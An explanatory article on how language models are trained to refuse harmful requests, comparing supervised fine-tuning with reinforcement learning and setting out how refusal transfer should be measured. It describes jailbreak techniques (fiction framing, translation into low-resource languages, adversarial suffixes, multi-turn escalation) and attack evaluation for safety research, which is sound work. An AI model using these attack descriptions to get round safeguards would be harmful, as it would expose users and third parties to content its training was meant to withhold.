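# Whether reinforcement-learned safety generalizes further than imitated refusals

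## How are language models taught to refuse harmful requests?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or defaming a neighbour, and to answer the rest. They use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most current models are trained with both, and researchers disagree about how much of a model's safety comes from each and which kind is more robust.

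Both methods start from a model that has already been pretrained. In pretraining, which uses by far the most text of any training stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

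A base model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with a request to write a letter to a person's employer making false accusations to ruin that person's reputation. A base model might continue with the letter, a list of similar requests, or a lecture on libel, depending on what tends to follow such sentences in its training text. Developers can remove some of the worst text before pretraining. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's corpus but put off filtering for individual kinds of harm until future models. Developers do the rest of the work in post-training, which covers everything done to the model after pretraining.

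### Copying a refusal

For SFT somebody has to supply the answer. A paid writer, or more often now another model, produces a reply to the letter request, perhaps: "I can't help with false accusations. If you have a real complaint about this person's conduct, I can help you set it out." Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that these words become more probable after that request. In symbols, SFT looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

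$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the example answer with its $n$ tokens, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of $|\mathcal{D}|$ such pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which assigns probabilities to the next token. Training makes the supplied answer as probable as possible, token by token. As Lambert explains, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the request's tokens do not count, so the model practises only answering.

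The training objective rewards the exact wording of the example refusal. It does not directly reward a different refusal that is equally firm and polite. The defamatory letter does not appear in the data, and it becomes less probable only because the refusal becomes more probable.

The collection $\mathcal{D}$ mixes ordinary requests and helpful answers with harmful requests and refusals, and the refusals can be a small part of it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates that a share of about 5% is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Safety material made up 1.6% of the SFT data for the model from which Beam got its safety behaviour. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a coefficient to weight harmful requests against harmless ones, and raising it may improve safety but reduce usefulness. *RISA* (2026), in its survey of past work, reports that an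 earlier study, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, found the same trade-off with the amount of safety data, where a little improved safety but too much led to refusals of safe prompts.

An imitated answer can also include the reasoning behind a refusal. For Beam, Reflection AI gave a model the company's written safety policy together with a request and had it produce several answers, each with its reasoning. A second model, acting as judge, discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining answers so that the reasoning no longer read like a recital of the policy. Beam's safety model then trained on the results without the policy in its input. This is still SFT, since the model learns to copy a fixed text.

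### Scoring the model's own answers

RL starts from the same request but supplies no answer, so the model isn't shown how to phrase a refusal. Instead, it samples its own answers, called rollouts. Suppose it produces eight, of which six decline and two contain the letter. A judge gives each refusal a 1 and each letter a 0, and training shifts probability from the letters to the refusals. The model then samples again from the slightly changed probabilities.

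The scores can come from several places. In the classic version, RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

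where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For safety, developers may use a language model as the judge instead. The rule that Reflection AI used for Beam is short. On a harmful request the model passes if it refuses or steers towards something safe, and fails if it answers; on a harmless request it passes only if it answers. The training mixture had five harmful tasks for each harmless one. Where an attacker had disguised the request, the judge also saw the plain intent behind the disguise, which the model in training had to work out for itself.

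With a score in hand, RL maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The model $\pi_\theta$ generates $y$ here, whereas the SFT objective took it from the data set. Researchers call these self-generated answers on-policy data. The second term penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when RL began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a model that moves too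 far from the reference can get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the model may also end up giving a single high-scoring reply. The penalty is standard, though some RL runs omit it.

The model normally receives one reward for its whole output. If it writes out its reasoning before replying, standard safety RL gives the reasoning and the reply the same score, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) points out. This signal is coarser than in SFT, where every token has its own target, but it covers the model's actual mistakes, so the two defamatory letters in the example count directly against the model.

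### SFT first, RL second

Deployed models seldom learn refusals only by imitation or only by reinforcement. The recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 had three steps. By Lambert's rough figures, these were SFT on about 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons, and then RL on about 31,000 prompts. Later recipes have added stages and far more data, but SFT still generally comes before RL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data in that model's post-training.

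SFT comes before RL because RL can only reinforce what the model already produces now and then. If none of the eight answers to the letter request is a refusal, there is no refusal to reward. SFT makes a refusal more likely to appear among them. Some training skips SFT, mostly outside safety. For example, base models can learn to reason through mathematics problems by RL alone.

The training stages can be closely intertwined, as they were for Beam. Reflection AI trained a separate safety model, first by SFT and then by RL, and left out of the RL stage any tasks the SFT version already handled reliably. It then trained the final Beam model on that model's own outputs to match this safety "teacher" and another teacher strong in coding and reasoning, a procedure called on-policy distillation. A model described as "RL-trained" has therefore usually had SFT first, and the RL stage may have covered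 precisely the requests where the copied refusals had failed.

### Direct preference optimization

A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), falls between these two. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains a model on fixed pairs of answers to the same request, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. For the letter request, the refusal would be the better answer and the letter the worse one.

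The derivation starts from the RL objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy under that objective has a known form: it is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. One can turn this around and write the reward in terms of the policy. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the awkward rescaling factor cancels, because only the difference between two rewards matters. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

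$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimizing the DPO loss makes the refusal more probable relative to the letter, and pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round affect the update most. DPO therefore learns from bad answers as well as good ones, as RL does, but it uses a fixed data set, as SFT does. The pairs may well come from the model's own earlier outputs, but the model does not sample new answers as it changes, so the data will not show any new kind of mistake it picks up during training.

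### Measuring refusal

A model that refuses the letter request when asked plainly may still write the letter if the request is disguised. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give an answer it should withhold. Some jailbreaks put the request inside a science-fiction story, some translate it into a language with little training data, and some append a string of odd-looking tokens that a search algorithm found to work.

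The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attempt } t\le K \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

where $q_i$ is the request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a successful attack. Lower is safer. But the number depends heavily on $J$ and $K$, which readers of a headline figure may never see.

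The choice of judge matters most when an answer neither refuses nor helps. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, gave them to three small open models and translated the replies back. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases scored the attack at 96.0%, while a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was scored it at 2.7%. In many cases, including the request for a letter, the target model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

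Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, independently, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. In the same study, Llama 2-7B, an older open model, gave no successful answers when it was asked each of the 50 requests once, with no attack. When it was asked each request 100 times in the same plain words, it gave at least one successful answer to half of them, according to the stricter judge, although some of the outputs were incoherent. Two models' attack success rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

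A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model would have looked excellent on the unsafe prompts alone, but it fully refused 38% of the safe ones. An early Mistral model refused hardly any of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

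Current models do far better on both counts, at least on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, harmless responses rose to 99.53% and refusals of benign requests to 0.34%. The tradeoff can be much larger during training. In Reflection AI's account of Beam, the RL stage raised the safety model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT version and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then undid part of the first change and most of the second. A method that appears to generalize well may just have made the model more reluctant to answer requests of any kind.

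To test whether refusals carry over to new situations, researchers use out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, whose prompts differ in a stated way from those in training. The prompts might be in a new language, involve a new category of harm, disguise the request, or take the form of a long conversation instead of a single question. Whether a test is OOD depends on the training data as much as on the test. For example, Reflection AI looked for prompts that broke each version of its safety model and added them to the SFT data for the next version, so those attacks were no longer OOD for that version.

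That cycle can only cover attacks that somebody has already found. Developers cannot list every harmful request in advance, in every language and under every pretext, so most of a model's safety has to come from generalizing from its training examples. Lambert holds that RLHF generalizes "far better across domains" than SFT on instructions, and other researchers summarize the broader idea as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Applied to safety, the claim is that a model trained by RL on its own scored answers will keep refusing harmful requests in more situations it wasn't trained on than a model that only copied example refusals.

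## What exactly is claimed, and what would show it?

Someone who says RL-trained safety generalizes better may be crediting the training algorithm, the source of the answers, the use of bad answers, or everything that usually comes with RL, taken together. A developer would act differently on each of these four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Four versions of the claim

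The algorithm claim, the most literal one, is that RL produces refusals that transfer better than those SFT produces from the same data. If this is true, a developer who wants robust refusals has to run RL, which requires sampling and scoring answers, because no improvement to the SFT data would make its refusals transfer as well.

"The same data" is hard to define, though, because SFT needs example answers and RL doesn't. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) gave both methods the same prompts to isolate the effect of the training method. But their SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, whereas the RL model wrote its own answers and a separate reward model scored them. So the source of the answers differed too, and only the RL model benefited from the preference data used to train the reward model. The number of answers can also differ. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes,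 SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an RL run that samples eight answers per prompt trains on eight times as many answers as an SFT run with one.

The own-answers claim is that a model learns more transferable refusals from its own answers than from copying another's. One reason to expect this, given in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), is that RL changes behaviour at points the model actually reaches. Suppose a model tends to open its reply to the defamatory letter request with "Dear Sir or Madam". Copying a refusal makes that opening less likely but doesn't train the model on what to write after it. In RL, the model sometimes writes that opening, and it is rewarded if it then breaks off and declines.

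Another reason has to do with how far training moves the model. Take the starting model's answers to a prompt, throw out the unsafe ones and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they total 1. Call the result $\pi_0^+$. If a share $\alpha$ of the original answers were safe, then for any distribution $r$ that contains only safe answers

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[r\,\|\,\pi_0] = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[r\,\|\,\pi_0^+]$$

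The first term is how far the model must move to become safe. If six of eight answers to the letter request are refusals, it is about 0.29. The second term is zero only if the model keeps its own refusals in their original proportions, so copying someone else's refusals moves it further than necessary. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) both prove versions of this result. Staying close to the starting model plausibly helps the model keep its old skills, but it is less obvious that staying close makes refusals carry over to new attacks.

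If the own-answers claim is true, a developer can keep SFT and change where the answers come from. Lee and colleagues told a frozen copy of the model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, used a guard model to discard unsafe replies, then removed the instruction and ran ordinary SFT on the remaining replies. On their smallest model, this took about a seventh as long as RL. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes another option, reworking outside answers until they look more like something the model would have written.

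The penalty claim is that pushing down bad answers adds something that good examples lack. A common RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) shows what this means in practice. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each a weight, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With six refusals scored 1 and two letters scored 0, each refusal gets a weight of about +0.58 and each letter about −1.73. SFT on the model's own safe answers would instead give each refusal a weight of 1 and each letter 0.

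The difference is smaller than it looks, since making refusals more likely already makes letters less likely. If the model draws fresh answers at every step, subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward doesn't change the average update at all, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

In that case, penalties mainly make the updates less noisy, and dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With a fixed set of answers, the terms no longer cancel, so penalties can change what the model learns on average. A developer who believes the penalty claim should save the model's failures and train against them, perhaps with a method that needs no new sampling, such as DPO.

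The recipe claim is that RL as developers usually run it works better in practice. That recipe often includes more prompts, more compute and written reasoning. For example, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, combined RL with a light SFT warm-up, reasoning before each answer, a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts, and separate rewards for safety and helpfulness. If the recipe claim is true, a developer can adopt the whole package and expect a safer model, but won't know which parts are needed. SFT might have done as well with the same prompts and compute.

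### A matched comparison

To test the algorithm claim, an experimenter would change only the training algorithm and keep the same starting checkpoint (the saved model from which training begins), prompts, number of rollouts, compute and scoring model. The main comparison is between RL and SFT, with SFT trained on answers that the model itself wrote and the scorer passed. Two more arms, or groups of trained models, help show where any advantage comes from.

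| Arm | Who writes the answers | When | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on copied refusals | another model | once, before training | discarded |
| SFT on own answers, fixed | the starting checkpoint | once, before training | discarded |
| SFT on own answers, refreshed | the model in training | at every step | discarded |
| RL | the model in training | at every step | penalized |

If the algorithm claim is right, RL will beat SFT on a fixed set of the model's own answers. If SFT on refreshed answers does as well as RL, the advantage came from keeping the answers up to date, and the penalties were unnecessary. If RL still wins, the likely cause is the penalties or the weighting of prompts. If the own-answers claim is right, both kinds of SFT on the model's own answers will beat SFT on copied refusals. If all four methods tie, people have been crediting RL with the effects of other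 parts of the training recipe.

Researchers have run parts of this design outside safety. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on science questions with and without the models' own fresh answers, and with and without penalties. Fresh answers protected old skills, and penalties made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data with protecting old skills, and reports that SFT only on the initial model's answers still caused severe forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used the same sampling and filtering in two SFT arms and varied only how often the model regenerated its answers. In *Aletheia* (2026), Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych removed one component at a time from the RL training of models that judge code, and found that both fresh answers and penalties helped. None of these experiments trained models to refuse and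 then tested how well the refusals transferred, so they can suggest but not confirm an explanation for safety.

Among safety studies, Kim and colleagues come close to the matched design. They trained their SFT and RL models from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, similar compute and eight answers per prompt. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers, so the study compares RL with copied refusals and can't separate the algorithm claim from the own-answers claim. Lee and colleagues compared RL with SFT on a model's own fixed answers, but the guard model that filtered the training answers also judged most of the safety tests, so a model that had only learned to satisfy that guard would have looked safe. The test judge should be a different model from the one that supplies the reward, as it was for Kim and colleagues.

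Smaller choices, such as the rule for filtering answers, can also decide the result. In one of their baselines, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$), so the model trains mostly on prompts it already answers safely. A fairer rule would keep every safe answer, even if it were the only safe one among eight samples.

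The prompts also have to suit the starting checkpoint. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. With eight answers and a model that refuses once in a hundred tries, only about 8% of groups are mixed. SFT on the model's own answers is hardly better off, since it finds a refusal to learn from in the same 8% of groups, while a copied refusal is always available. An experimenter could therefore make copying look better or worse just by changing how hard the prompts are. Chen and colleagues also found that the winner between GRPO and self-generated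 SFT changed from one model family to another, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment from more than one starting checkpoint.

Matching the number of training updates does not equalize compute. Venkatkrishna and colleagues matched updates, yet at the largest size full RL used about five times as much compute as DPO, even after counting the compute needed to produce DPO's data. The SFT arms should be able to use the compute they save for more answers or more passes through the data. They also need equally careful tuning, since a badly chosen learning rate can ruin either method. Shenfeld and colleagues handled this by training dozens of models with different settings for each method and comparing the best trade-offs each could reach.

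### What the refusals should transfer to

A model might generalize well to new jailbreaks and badly to new languages. Experimenters should test at least six kinds of transfer and report each one separately:

- New attack families. Training should leave out a whole family, such as every role-play jailbreak, and not just some of its prompts. Averages across families can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without it against strings found by search, but less safe when another model kept rewriting the request.
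- New domains of harm. A model that trained on weapons and hate speech but never on fraud would face requests about fraud. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses 20 jailbreak attacks and 44 categories of harmful prompts in its tests, which is enough variety to study attacks and domains separately if training omits some of each.
- New languages and encodings, such as Zulu or a simple cipher. Testers also need to check that the model can answer harmless requests in the same form. A model that can't read the cipher will give no harmful answers, but it hasn't learned to refuse.
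- Long conversations. A user might ask for a template for a formal complaint, then add a neighbour's name, and only then bring in the false accusation. No message before the last looks harmful.
- Tool use. A model with access to email could send the defamatory letter instead of just drafting it. The judge then has to check what the model did, because a polite refusal might come after the email has gone.
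- Attackers who adapt to the model. They read its replies and revise their prompts, or use its internals to search for weak points. Each trained model needs its own fresh attack with the same budget, since a stored prompt that broke one model may fail on another for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Results from the last kind of test depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Kim and colleagues optimized three of their four attacks directly against each model. Their search-based attack on reasoning models targeted the start of the written reasoning, because targeting the answer after it would have taken too much computation. An attacker with more resources might do better. Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also tested only single messages, and Jia and colleagues ran no targeted adversarial attacks. These results therefore can't show whether refusals survive a long conversation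 or carry over to tool use.

### Over-refusal and sample size

Every safety score needs an over-refusal score beside it, from the same model with the same settings. Averaging the two isn't enough, because the average can hide a large difference in over-refusal. Chen and colleagues average three harmful-response rates with the rate of refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts. On one 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO had a lower (better) average than self-generated SFT, 16.1% against 19.1%. But GRPO refused 25.6% of the harmless prompts and SFT only 1.6%, so few developers would see the result as a clear win for GRPO.

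It is better to compare the methods at equal levels of over-refusal. Kim and colleagues trained models with each method on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful, and plotted safety against compliance with harmless requests. If one method's curve lies above the other's throughout, that method is safer at any level of over-refusal. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many needless refusals a developer will accept.

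The tests must also be large enough. Suppose that one model has a true attack success rate of 5% and another 8%. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of prompts per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.05(0.95)+0.08(0.92)\big]}{(0.08-0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

Kim and colleagues used HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests. With that many independent prompts, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 8% is only about 41%. For 80% power, the higher rate would have to be about 10%. Over-refusal tests have the same problem. XSTest's 250 safe prompts can reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 5% from one of about 12%, but not from one of 8%.

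The prompts also have to be independent. An experimenter could reach 1,060 by applying 20 jailbreaks to each of 53 requests, but a model that complies with one jailbroken version of a request is more likely to comply with another. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.2, those 1,060 prompts provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. Giving both models the same prompts can help, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts where their results differ. In the extreme case where the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, about 260 prompts would be enough.

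Testing on more prompts can't make up for having only one trained model per method. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data and in which answers the model samples, so experimenters repeat it with different random seeds. Suppose attack success rate varies across runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from chance alone, almost as large as the difference between 5% and 8%. With five seeds per method, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

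All of this could be done with small models. Kim and colleagues trained each of their 1.5-billion-parameter models on four GPUs in 5 to 10 hours. At that rate, four arms with five seeds each would take 400 to 800 GPU-hours, not counting testing. But the result might not hold for larger models. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that the benefit of fresh answers shrank as their models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

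## What did the "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" experiments find?

The experiments behind this slogan trained models to summarize posts, play a card game, follow street directions or solve mathematics problems, and then changed the task. None trained a model to refuse anything. RL transferred better than SFT in several of these settings, though later work attributes much of its advantage to the data each method received. The results may not carry over to refusals, which differ from these tasks in several relevant ways.

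### An early comparison

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF before the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" appeared. It used LLaMA 7B, an early open model. Models trained to summarize Reddit posts were tested on news articles. Models trained to follow instructions were tested on a mixture of requests from other public collections and on a harder set in which each request contained several steps. GPT-4 judged how often a model's answer beat a reference answer.

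RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or new. Kirk and colleagues also measured the generalization gap, the score on familiar inputs minus the score on new ones, because a model can score higher everywhere without generalizing better. The gap was about the same for both methods on news articles and on the easier instructions. RLHF's gap was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions.

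The study also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. This did better than RLHF at summarizing but worse at following instructions, so at least some of the benefit came from having a reward model and did not require RL. The reward model had been trained on human comparisons that SFT never used, about 64,000 of them for summarizing. The study therefore supports the recipe claim but provides little evidence about the algorithm. One drawback of RLHF was that its summaries of any one post varied much less, and a stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety.

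### Cards and street directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) chose two tasks whose rules they could change between training and test. In one, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 solves the training version, but the test version needs a different equation, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

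In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a real city, one action at a time. During training it turns by compass point, such as "northwest", but in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "slightly left". In both tasks the prompt states which rule applies, so the model doesn't have to guess that it has changed. Each task also has a version with images.

Both methods started from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, which had already been through some SFT. One arm continued with SFT on expert answers and the other switched to RL, with equal compute. A program supplied the reward. On cards, a correct equation earned 5 points, a legal equation that didn't equal 24 lost 1, and most illegal equations lost 3. When an attempt failed, the program reported the failure and let the model try again, with up to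 five checks on cards and two in navigation.

| Task | Change at test | Start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | face cards count 11 to 13 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | face cards count 11 to 13 | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Cards, images | red suits, not black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, text | relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
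| Navigation, images | cities worldwide, not just New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

In every row, RL improved on the starting checkpoint and SFT fell below it. SFT's most striking drop was to 1.3%. In a failed example that Chu and colleagues print, the prompt offers only turns such as left and right, but an over-trained model answers "northwest". The model followed a habit it learned from SFT instead of the instruction in the prompt, which is a fair meaning for "memorizes".

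The navigation percentages for relative directions count single steps. Whole routes are much harder, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of them under the new rule. The worldwide benchmark has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline there amounts to one route, but the gap between RL's 14 successes and SFT's 2 would be hard to attribute to chance. Overall, SFT made performance under the changed conditions worse. RL training carried over only in part, and on cards with the new rule the RL model still failed about 85% of the hands.

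Equal compute also meant unequal amounts of training text. By Chu and colleagues' estimate, SFT costs $6N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. RL costs the same for each token it trains on, plus $2N$ for each token it processes while sampling, and on cards there were about six of those for every training token. The ratio of costs per training token is then

$$\frac{6N + 6\times 2N}{6N} = 3$$

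With the same compute budget, SFT therefore trained on roughly three times as many tokens as RL, all under a single rule. Its scores under the new rule fell as training went on, so the gap between SFT and RL would probably have been smaller if both had trained on the same number of tokens.

RL succeeded only when SFT had gone far enough to stabilize the format of the model's answers, but no further. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the card game without any prior SFT, every run failed. The untuned model rambled, in one case starting to write a Python program, and the reward program could find no answer to score. RL also failed after too much SFT. Starting from a checkpoint whose accuracy under the new navigation rule was already below 1%, it never recovered the lost ability.

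RL's gain also depended on retries. With the same compute, its gain on the new card rule was 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten checks per hand, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and only 0.48 with one, when the model answered once and got no feedback. The SFT model had copied single expert answers and never practised correcting itself. Chu and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by running SFT on flawed attempts followed by the program's messages. Performance under the new rule still got worse. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself and not from its data, though later experiments make that conclusion hard to defend.

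### More answers, longer training

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they varied who wrote the answers and how many there were. The smaller data sets had one correct answer per problem, while the larger ones had about 138,000 answers in total, to match the number of rollouts in the RL run.

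| Author of the SFT answers | One per problem | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT scores well below RL when the two are matched by problems, but about the same when they are matched by total rollouts. In the rollout-matched comparison, the mixture scores 0.6 points above RL. That lead is no larger than the standard error of the difference, and the study has only one training run per method, so it is safer to treat the result as a tie. A repeat on Qwen3-8B-Base was also about even, with the best mixture at 42.6 and RL at 42.5.

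The tie still shows that copying can generalize. But it required answers from a model that had already been through RL, so a developer couldn't use this method to avoid running RL. When SFT copied only the stronger model, it stayed seven points behind RL even with 138,000 answers. The tie fits the own-answers claim better than the algorithm claim, though the answers came from the finished RL model rather than the starting checkpoint.

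Answer format may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge with up to ten options per question, the model trained to copy one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below chance. It more likely stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read than lost all its knowledge. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which this model trailed the RL-trained model.

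Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more training answers to a greater variety of solution methods. They used another model to label the methods, found 138 of them, and saw that larger data sets covered more of the rare ones. When they removed training answers that used rare methods, the resulting model used those methods less on new tasks. The number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that relied on them fell from 108 to 40.

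They support this with a proof about a one-layer network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one common and the rest rare. SFT generalizes to answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its data for that question and can fail on those that make up less than $1/K$. RL learns all $K$ equally because each earns the same reward. But real RL doesn't sample every possible answer, and the drop in variety that Kirk and colleagues measured gives reason to doubt that it spreads its probability so evenly.

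Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that short training runs can make SFT look worse than it is. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning from a larger model. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of much better mathematics scores and little or negative transfer to other areas. Over eight passes, scores in other areas typically fell, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

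This recovery depended on the model's size, the training data and the training settings. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way gained little or got worse. Training on human-written solutions, which were short and of uneven quality, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the science questions to 38.4%. Sixteen passes over the data at a high, constant learning rate produced the broad decline that people associate with SFT.

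One of Ren and colleagues' data sets uses a game similar to Chu and colleagues' card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on long worked solutions to this game raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Chu and colleagues' expert answers gave the cards and the final equation, without the search for it. The models also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that SFT transfers better when the answers include the procedure and not just the result.

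The two studies found conflicting results on repetition. Ren and colleagues got better transfer from eight passes over 2,500 examples than from one pass over 20,000, with the same number of updates. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of answers did worse than using more distinct ones at equal compute. Their data and learning rates differed, and neither result settles what would happen with refusals, which are usually much shorter than worked solutions. Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but they did not match compute and do not claim that SFT is better in general.

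### Changes inside the model

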